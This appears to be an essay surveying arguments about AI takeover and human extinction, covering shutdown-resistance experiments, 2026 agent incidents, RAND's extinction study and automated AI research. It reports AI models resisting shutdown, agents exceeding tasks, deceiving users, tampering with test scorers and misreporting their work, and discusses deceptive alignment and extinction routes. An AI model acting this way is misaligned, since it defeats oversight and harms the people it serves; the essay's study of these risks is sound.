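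Barnett thinks conflict between AI and humans would usually be destructive enough to make trade the better option. Many social scientists hold that war generally leaves parties worse off than trade does, even when they care nothing for each other, and he sees no reason why this would not apply to AI. Powerful countries do not constantly attack weaker ones, and he attributes this more to the losses war would bring them than to kindness.

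Wei Dai, another participant in Leong's discussion, replied that economists have not settled what causes wars, and that a war can start because the two sides disagree about who would win. In his example, the AI side thinks it has a 99% chance of winning, while people put their own chance at 50%. If each side demands at least what it expects to get by fighting, their demands add up to 149% of what a war would leave. No settlement can satisfy both sides unless they expect the war to destroy at least about a third of everything.

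Dung concedes that the outcome is hard to predict if AI systems do not act together or are only partly misaligned. He thinks an attempted takeover is plausible if AI acts as a single agent and does not care at all about people's freedom or welfare. But he defines misalignment much more broadly, as any departure from what the designers want. The fourth premise therefore depends on the extreme form of misalignment, while most of the support for the third concerns misalignment in the broad sense.

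The conclusion can shift in a similar way, because "disempowerment" can be relative or absolute. Barnett roughly expects relative disempowerment, in which people live well but receive less than 1% of the world's income, and he does not much mind it. Dung said he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction, so evidence that AI systems will earn most of the world's income would not establish his conclusion.

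### Whether useful AI needs unlimited goals

Instrumental convergence is most dangerous in a system that takes every opportunity to advance its goal. Grace argues that useful AI need not be like this. A household robot could keep a house tidy by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation, without looking for new ways to make it tidier. At the other extreme, a system that controls a room's temperature might build a mining empire to pay for better heating. Many systems fall between these extremes, pursuing a goal fairly well but ignoring most of the strange ways to achieve it.

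Grace expects buyers to prefer something in between. A company that asks an AI system to raise profits does not want it to bribe a regulator, so a system without limits would be a bad product long before it threatened humanity. Many employers likewise prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. But she adds that buyers do not bear all the harm their systems do to others, so they would probably choose AI that is more single-minded than is best for society.

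A reader of her essay replied that competition would push further in that direction, because an AI trying to be the best possible investor will make more money than one trying to act like a human investor. This seems likely where the owner keeps the profits and strangers suffer the losses, but less likely where the owner has to pay the fine.

Deadlines can also limit goals. A chess player who cares only about winning her current game gains nothing by leaving it to raise money for better training. Grace thinks there may be little demand for AI with very long-term goals, since people rarely plan a century ahead, but she concedes that training might produce such goals by accident. Another reader objected that a short deadline might not offer much protection, because powerful AI could do in a year what takes people far longer.

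### Values that are close but not identical

Dung's third premise requires only some misalignment, and Grace doubts that a small amount would be catastrophic. Most people do not think that a future shaped by somebody else's values would be as bad as an empty universe. A future shaped by an AI system with values inside the human range would be no worse. A system with values slightly outside that range might also be safe, if laws and incentives could keep its behaviour acceptable, as they do with many selfish people. Anyone who predicts disaster therefore has to show that developers can't get an AI system's values close enough to human values, and nobody knows how close they need to be.

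Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single component, such as the dislike of boredom, could produce a terrible future. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet AI that learns from photographs almost never leaves out the nose. People forget whole components when they write a list from memory, whereas a system that learns from many examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong.

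But values are harder to check than faces. Anyone can see that a nose is missing, whereas developers can observe what a system does but have to infer what it values. Grace herself describes the most worrying exception, in which a system might understand that it is in training and pretend to have the values its developers want. Its real values could then be almost anything, and more examples would not necessarily solve this, because the system could give the right answer to all of them.

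### The comparison with corporations

Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from humanity's, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, we should expect them to take control of the future and ruin it. Corporations do cause serious problems, but most people do not expect them to end humanity. If the reason is that corporations consist of people, or are not clever or single-minded enough, the argument about AI has to include that difference as a premise.

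Proponents of the economic argument can point out that companies still depend on employees who can refuse a harmful order or tell a newspaper about it. Replacing them with AI systems would remove that check unless the AI systems refused too. If AI systems had also replaced the directors, there might be nobody inside the company to object to the harm. The record of corporations is therefore much less reassuring about companies with no human employees than about companies that have them.

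Grace concluded that AI was reasonable to worry about, but that she could not see how anyone would come to think a catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Her objections support this middle position, because most of them concern quantities that nobody has measured, such as how single-minded AI systems will be. Those quantities could turn out to be at dangerous levels.

### From resisting shutdown to causing a catastrophe

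A simpler objection is that people could switch off a misbehaving AI. The usual replies are that instrumental convergence would lead AI systems to resist, and that some have already done so in experiments. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that neither reply establishes what it needs to. He sets out the reply from experiments in three steps:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
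2. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so as well.
3. Without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad doubts that critics will dispute the first two claims, but the third does not follow from them. A system that has to finish some sums might ignore an order to stop because it takes finishing to be its job. That does not mean it would ignore the order if finishing them would kill everyone.

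Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of math problems. Partway through, the researchers told the models that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4's was still 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

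A team at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown altogether when the instructions explained how to comply. They also stopped when told they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. This is hard to explain if the models had a strong drive to preserve themselves, and easier if they had been unsure which instruction mattered more. Thorstad also notes that nothing harmful was at stake in the original study, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

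He finds a similar gap in the reply that appeals to instrumental convergence. Staying switched on would help with many goals, but an AI system may have several goals at once, and a catastrophe would defeat some of them. To conclude that it would resist being switched off even then, one has to assume that it gives little or no weight to human welfare.

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will resist shutdown. Elliott Thornley showed that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects to do better by continuing will try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that a request to stop also gives the system information. Suppose a system expects continuing to be worth 10 units, then infers from its operators' request that there is a 1% chance continuing would lead to a disaster worth minus 10,000 units. Continuing is now worth about minus 90, so the system should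 stop. But if it does not care about the disaster, continuing is still worth 10, and the request serves only as a warning that somebody is about to switch it off.

Another result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training puts no limits on a system's goals in situations it has never encountered. If every goal consistent with its training is equally likely, goals that favour shutting down can be a tiny minority. Thorstad considers this assumption unrealistic, because an AI system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never encountered one.

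Thorstad's criticism shows that the argument needs an extra premise about how little AI systems care about people, but it does not show that the premise is false. Dung's strong reading of misalignment supplies such a premise. Nobody can safely run an experiment that would settle whether it is true, so the evidence will have to come from lower-stakes cases. If AI systems apply good lessons to new situations as well as Thorstad thinks, they may also carry over bad habits.

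Thorstad also warns that preventing resistance can make AI less useful, a loss he calls a "safety tax". Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they keep running. In one of Thorstad's examples, such an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two moves, or five if it presses a button. The agent presses the button only about half the time, however many more coins the longer game offers. Companies in close competition might be reluctant to accept this loss of usefulness.

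### What AI agents did in 2026

By 2026, AI agents had acted against their users' intentions outside experiments designed to provoke such behavior. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases. In 25 of them, the agent both knowingly exceeded its task and acted deceptively, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the records, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

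The cases on METR's list show that some misalignment already exists, which supports the weak reading of Dung's third premise. They do not show how often agents misbehave, because METR chose 18 of them from its own tests for being interesting and took most of the others from documents that AI companies had published. METR warns that much worse incidents may have gone unreported or unnoticed.

In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it, and they rarely seemed motivated to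 deceive people. Some agents recruited others to end their own runs early for the benefit of the group.

The incident is good evidence that an AI system can cause serious harm in pursuit of a trivial goal. Some agents also tried to get passwords and shared computing infrastructure, as instrumental convergence would predict. But they did so to do well in the test, and agents that ended their own runs were not putting survival above everything else. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such investigations should establish, among other things, whether particular training had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

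OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026, a few weeks before the planned release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles.

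Both sides of the dispute over Grace's essay can find support in this. The model became more persistent and less willing to stay within limits, as her critic might have predicted, although OpenAI had not yet established the cause. OpenAI also decided that the model was not fit to sell, as Grace would expect, but that decision does not show that the model wanted power. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* notes that OpenAI had also disclosed cases of agents improperly accessing government websites and other systems, so the problem was not confined to one unreleased model.

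Developers' formal risk assessments have been more reassuring, but part of that reassurance may not last. According to METR (2025), Anthropic gave three general reasons for thinking its model Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage: it was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. The first two reasons, which concern ability, weaken as models improve, and later Anthropic models can complete much longer tasks. Any similar case for newer models has to depend more on their goals, which are harder to check.

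### Exceeding a task and seeking lasting power

A system that breaks rules to complete a task is not necessarily seeking power that lasts beyond the task. Suppose an AI agent uses a password without permission. If its only goal is to finish the task, it has no reason to keep the password afterwards. It would be much more worrying if the agent saved the password for later, gave it to copies doing unrelated work, or accepted a worse result on the task to keep it.

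The motives found in the Hugging Face incident fit the less worrying description, but investigators studied only about a week of activity. OpenAI has said agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after that week. Lack of ability may also explain some of the agents' restraint. METR thinks the agents in its catalogue were well short of being able to keep a rogue system running against a determined effort to shut it down. Their failure to gain lasting power is therefore weak evidence about what more capable systems would attempt.

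The distinction could also become less important if AI did most of the work. An agent with a one-hour task has little use for power after the hour is over, but a system assigned to keep an electricity company profitable has a task with no end. If it exceeded its authority, as some agents do today, it might accumulate money, permissions and political influence year after year and resist anyone who tried to take them away, all while pursuing only the goal its owners gave it.

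## Whether losing control leads to extinction

Losing control of an AI system would not necessarily lead to extinction, so that step needs its own support. For example, an AI system could resist every attempt to take an electricity company away from it, and so control something people need, without killing anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, so some may adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who argues that losing control would lead to extinction therefore has to explain why nobody could stop the disaster and why no group of survivors could carry on.

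Extinction is a demanding standard. A disaster that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 people alive, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.99995% of the population. But humanity's survival so far is only limited reassurance. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped people out if they had happened now, and that human activity has added new threats.

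A small group with firm control of AI would keep at least its own members alive, so the argument that AI could cause extinction has to assume that nobody has control. People might then lose the means to live, or AI systems might kill them.

### Losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose necessities even if no AI system had the goal of harming them. In what they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, so food and heating may become unaffordable while the economy produces more than ever.

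Suppose a hectare of farmland yields five tonnes of wheat a year, which sells for $250 a tonne. If an AI company offers the farmer $10,000 a year to cover the hectare with solar panels, wheat would have to sell for at least $2,000 a tonne to match the offer. A person who lived on bread would need about a quarter of a tonne a year, which would then cost $500 instead of about $63. Someone who received $10,000 a year from shares could easily pay that, but someone who earned $300 a year could not.

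Some necessities might disappear because too few people could pay for them. If a factory that makes insulin costs $500 million a year to run, ten million patients can cover the cost at $50 each. If only 100,000 of them still have money, each has to pay $5,000. Kulveit and colleagues expect such goods to become more expensive and then effectively unavailable. Meanwhile, goods that depend mostly on cheap thinking, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might be abundant.

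"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction or similar outcomes", partly because human flourishing takes substantial resources. But survival takes far fewer resources than flourishing. High prices would kill the poorest people first, and a family that owned its field could eat its own wheat whatever the market price, unless a tax on the land's new value forced it to sell. Prices alone would therefore cause extinction only if every landowner sold their land. It seems more likely that the remaining owners would lose their land by force or through a change in the law, or that the machine economy would damage the climate or water supply so badly that even self-sufficient farmers could not live.

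Grace's 2026 essay on unemployment and extinction gives a reason to think owners would not be safe. People get what they want by earning wages, but also by investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Grace finds it implausible that AI could make people unemployable while people still did well at persuasion and political strategy. An investor might lose her savings to AI systems that understood the market better, and then lose the political argument about whether to compensate her. Grace considers deliberate extermination an extreme case of using competence to get one's way, and she expects these more familiar methods to ruin people even if extermination never happens.

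She accepts that if people lost only their jobs, the upheaval would be immense but would probably not lead to extinction, and that mass unemployment could happen without extinction if AI cared about people in the right way. One reader objected that even if a single person owned all the AI, that person and their family would still have plenty to eat. Another replied that this assumes the AI would care at least slightly about what its owner wanted, and that nobody knows how to ensure that.

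This exchange suggests that unemployment and extinction are less closely linked than the essay implies. Unemployment helps explain why most people would be unable to protect themselves. But whether anyone survived would depend on the AI systems' goals, so the argument again relies on the alignment premise.

### What AI still needs from people

AI systems depend on people to run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines. If 5% of a data centre's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would be left after 14 years, though the electricity would probably fail long before that. A system that aimed to keep running would therefore have a reason to keep people alive until machines could do this work. This self-sufficiency condition makes deliberate extinction depend on the physical part of the capability premise.

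AI could become self-sufficient without being able to do most of the work people are paid for, because a machine economy doesn't need anyone to cut hair, teach children or cook restaurant meals. But AI would have to do every task that keeps the machines running, from mining to chip production.

A system could partly avoid the need for human labour by stockpiling spare chips and solar panels, which might keep it running for 20 years while crude robots learned to build better ones. It could also keep 100,000 technicians alive, pay or threaten them to work, and kill everyone else. Its need for human labour would then delay extinction without saving most people.

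AI does not appear close to meeting the condition. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown before it could cause even a loss of control. To outlive people, a system would also need to be able to maintain a power grid. That could change quickly once robots are common, because new software can give existing robots new abilities. RAND warns of the possibility that "millions of proliferated robots are a software update away" from serving as bodies for hostile AI.

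The condition also restrains a system only if it understands what it depends on and has goals that require it to keep running. A system that overestimated its robots might kill the only people who could repair them. A system whose only goal was to get the highest possible score by Friday would have no reason to keep a power station running after that.

AI could also cause deaths that no system had planned. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe several ways this could happen in a world that AI already runs. The AI might have an incomplete idea of what people need. If it overlooked their need for fresh water, it would devote as few resources as possible to supplying it. People might be safe for decades, until a new technology let the AI provide everything else without fresh water. The AI might also mistake something lethal for a benefit, such as an addictive drug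 that made people feel happy. Or it might fail to notice pollution that became more dangerous as the economy grew.

In another of their scenarios, the AI stops working. Nobody understands the machines that produce the food, and people have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps in the middle of violent conflict. This is the self-sufficiency problem in reverse, because here people can't manage without AI. Growiec and Prettner think that whether this would threaten humanity's existence depends on the state of the world at the time.

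### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or gases that heat the planet. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

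The table combines Vermeer's account with passages from the report quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Threat | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Even all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads could not target everyone or irradiate all usable farmland |
| Pathogens | Cannot be ruled out | A combination might be almost 100% lethal, but AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves |
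| Heating the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases would be enough |

The heating scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The gas required would weigh less than the plastic that people produce in a year. The researchers also accepted that threats could combine. A pathogen would not have to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

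Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as its objective, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that nobody stopped it, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but he thinks each extinction scenario would be immensely difficult to carry out.

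These difficulties are evidence against a sudden AI attack on a world that people still run. They are weaker evidence against the extinction step, which assumes people have already lost control. AI systems that ran the chemical plants would not have to break into them, and they would have less need to deceive people who had no power to intervene. If their robots could also do the maintenance, the only item on RAND's list they would still need is the objective of causing extinction.

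Extinction might not even require an AI that has it as an objective. RAND's researchers held that extinction through greenhouse gases could not happen unintentionally, because anyone producing that much gas would have to hide it from human observers. But hiding it would be unnecessary if the observers could not stop the production. An industry that nobody could shut down might then release the gases as a by-product, much as Growiec and Prettner describe. It would still have to produce an enormous quantity of unusual chemicals for some other purpose, and its AI systems would have to ignore the consequences for years.

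*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, raises the related objection that an AI system could take control after relatively few deaths and cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. It compares this to conquest, in which attackers rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population.

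The example shows that it is much easier to conquer people than to exterminate them, but it is less helpful on what happens after conquest. The occupiers murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, while most of the rest of the population survived. Control gave the occupiers the power to kill, but their aims determined whom they killed.

The point about time is stronger. Suppose AI had a 0.1% chance of wiping people out each year after they permanently lost control. The chance of extinction would be about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. The annual chance might fall, though, if AI systems settled into stable habits or people found somewhere safer to live. A forecast of extinction after a loss of control therefore needs a deadline, because the probability could be much lower for this century than for all of the future.

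The Existential Risk Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three methods, when an AI far more intelligent than people might find others. One commenter asked for an example of such a method. It is reasonable to doubt that three researchers thought of every method, but that doubt does not establish how likely other methods are to exist.

### Ruling without killing

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) discusses the argument that AI will dominate people as people dominate other animals. One objection it lists is that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent.

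Many colonised peoples survived, which is a good reason not to treat domination and extermination as the same thing. But colonial rulers often needed the population alive to provide labour, taxes and crops. Where settlers mainly wanted land, Indigenous populations often collapsed, through disease as well as violence. A self-sufficient machine economy would be more like the settlers, since it would have a use for the land but not for the people. Even so, Indigenous peoples in North America survived losing control of the continent. Kulveit and colleagues describe these peoples' cultures as in some ways more vibrant than ever, though marginal within modern states.

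Keeping people alive might also be very cheap for a rich economy run by AI systems. If feeding and housing each of eight billion people cost $2,000 a year, the total would be $16 trillion, about a seventh of what the world now produces. That would be about 0.014% of the output of an economy a thousand times as large. AI systems that cared even slightly about people might pay that.

Competition would do little to stop AI companies from paying for people's upkeep. If doing so slowed the growth of one group of companies from 10% a year to 9.986%, rivals that started at the same size and paid nothing would need more than 5,000 years to become twice as large as that group. But AI systems that gave human life no weight would have no reason to accept even that small loss of growth.

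The estimate also leaves out what else the machines could do with the Earth. People need breathable air, moderate temperatures and some of the sunlight. An AI economy could set aside 1% of the land for people and lose little output, but it could not give them a separate atmosphere. If its factories ran best on a much hotter planet, keeping people alive might mean giving up much of its potential output. It would give up far less if most of its industry were in space.

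Some economists would add that trade could continue, since people would still have a comparative advantage in something while compute was scarce. But the benefits of trade do not explain why the stronger side would let the weaker side keep its property. Suppose a person's work is worth $1 a day to the machine economy, while the land and energy that person uses are worth $20. The machines would gain more from taking the land than from buying the work, unless they lost more than they gained by taking it. That might happen if people could fight back, or if AI systems relied on the same property laws for protection from one another. People's safety would then depend on those laws or on their ability to fight, rather than on trade.

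### What a price on doom can show

Growiec and Prettner combine such outcomes in a formula with four probabilities:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives by some date, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the important decisions. p₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start. p₄ is the chance that, if its goals start out aligned, the AI is not corrigible, meaning that it won't correct them when they turn out to be wrong. With invented values of 50%, 50%, 40% and 30%, the first term is 10% and the second is 4.5%, so the chance of doom is 14.5%.

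The formula has no separate step for extinction. Once AI has taken over and is either misaligned or impossible to correct, the outcome counts as doom by definition, whether humans go extinct or are permanently disempowered. Someone who thinks only 30% of such cases would end in extinction would multiply 14.5% by 0.3 to get about 4.4%.

Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for everyone should accept in return for faster growth, rather than estimating the four probabilities. In their main example, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year. The answer depends mostly on how much people value extra wealth. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling is equally valuable, the planner would accept a 45% chance of immediate extinction. Under a more cautious assumption that Growiec and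 Prettner consider realistic, the planner would accept a chance of less than 1 in 100,000.

The cautious version measures welfare as 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence. Someone who consumes 100 times subsistence already has a welfare of 0.99, and no amount of growth can raise it above 1. That person would have little reason to accept even a 2% risk of death in exchange for unlimited wealth.

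Their best-known results concern willingness to pay. Using the logarithmic version, they find that removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever. In an economy that grows by 30% a year, this would leave people only about eight years behind where they would otherwise have been.

The 10% is an assumption, so the result is not evidence that the risk is that high. By the same formula, removing a 1% risk would be worth about 19% of consumption a year, and removing a 0.1% risk about 2%. Even 2% is far more than the world spends on making AI safe, so the argument for spending more does not require a high probability of extinction. But it does depend on expecting rapid growth, because the planner is paying to protect a very rich future.

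The calculation also sets welfare after doom at zero, as if everyone had died. People who lived comfortably without any control over their future would have lost something important, but many would probably still prefer that life to death. If losing control is more likely to lead to such a life than to extinction, the planner should pay less to prevent it than these figures suggest.

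## Loss of control without broad economic replacement

People could still lose control of AI if the economic premises are false and it stays too uneven or too expensive to replace most workers. The second term of the formula for total probability covers these cases. The table lists three ways this could happen and what each requires in place of the economic steps.

| Route | Instead of the capability premise | Instead of the cost premise | Instead of the replacement step |
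|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | AI can do most of the work of improving AI | A few AI companies can afford it | AI improves faster than its developers can test or correct it |
| A few expensive systems | AI beats people at some military or scientific tasks | The results are worth the price to at least one government or company | The buyer gives the AI access to weapons, networks or laboratories |
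| One superhuman system | AI far exceeds people at planning, persuasion and technology | Somebody can afford to build and run it | The AI takes power that nobody gave it |

For all of humanity to lose control, each route also needs the premise about alignment.

### Automating AI research

To speed up its own research, an AI company needs AI that can write code, run experiments and make sense of the results, but this AI need not be able to replace accountants or plumbers. The company can also pay far more for this research work than most employers would pay for office work, since a better model may bring in billions of dollars. AI could therefore become very good at improving AI while most people's jobs stayed much as they were.

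People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for several different things, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate. AI research is automatable when AI, working on its own, can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when an AI company's progress keeps speeding up even if it adds no more researchers or chips. Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because good ideas might get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

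A self-sustaining acceleration of AI research would leave developers less time to test each new system and build safeguards. A smaller speed-up could also be dangerous. In May 2026 METR criticised an argument in one of Anthropic's risk reports because it did not account for the possibility that research would accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

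In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The scale, as Raj describes it in *AI is now building AI*, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the research and development was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

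Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. No standard method exists for such measurements. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The index also measures the share of work that AI does, not how much faster research gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster. The remaining human work would limit the speed, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

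OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which its post *Research acceleration* (2026) describes as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help may save researchers a lot of time but could not run a laboratory. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

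The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

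METR's estimate for the overall acceleration is wider, at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that the benchmarks favour tasks with easily verified answers, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism in a response that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

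Faster research does not mean that the resulting models are already dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

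r × e × c > 1

Here c is how much AI's score rises when algorithms improve, e is how much research effort grows when the score rises, and r is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows.

If algorithms become 1% more efficient, training a model of the same ability takes about 1% less compute. By their estimate, this would raise the score by about 0.065 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by about 1%. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient, matching the original gain. If each point adds more than 15%, each round brings a bigger gain than the last, and progress accelerates without further help.

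Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each additional point in a model's score has raised programmers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made programmers more productive at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high.

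Feedback below the threshold can still make a large difference. At 9% a point, a 1% improvement leads to further improvements of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, bringing the total to more than double the original gain. A company could therefore progress about twice as fast as it would without the feedback, even though the feedback could not sustain acceleration by itself. This is one way to reconcile METR's finding with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

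The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the return has been rising. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model scored less than five points above Mythos 5, that doubling would be more than 15% per point.

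But people are bad at judging their own productivity, and their tasks are only part of research. If staff were 12 times as productive while the company's progress had only about doubled, something else must have limited that progress. The newer figures make the 9% look less reliable, but they don't show that Anthropic has passed the threshold.

### Experiments, chips and narrow progress

The main objection to this route is that AI research requires computing power for experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If an experiment occupies 10,000 chips for a week, an AI system that designs it in one minute still has to wait a week for the result. The system might need fewer experiments if it chose them better, but nobody knows how many fewer. Some algorithms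 also work well only in very large models, so a company that discovers one might have to wait for enough chips to use it.

Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute use to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. The rapid progress would then stop unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

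METR did not find significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress at Anthropic, but according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The post suggests that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of faster progress, with a speed-up of somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times, seems too little data for such a forecast. But the post notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so cautious forecasts have not done well either.

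Money can relieve some bottlenecks. A company with a better model can earn more and buy more chips, even if AI has little effect on the wider economy. Local opposition to data centres may limit this. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Perhaps the most important uncertainty is whether faster research would improve AI at everything or only at tasks whose results are easy to check. AI might become superhuman at programming and mathematics but remain poor at negotiation and management. Such a system could do serious damage by hacking, but it would probably need broader skills to keep power over people. Cunningham and colleagues consider the narrower improvement more likely in the near term. They also think a narrow system might discover better ways of learning, which would then make AI better at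 everything else.

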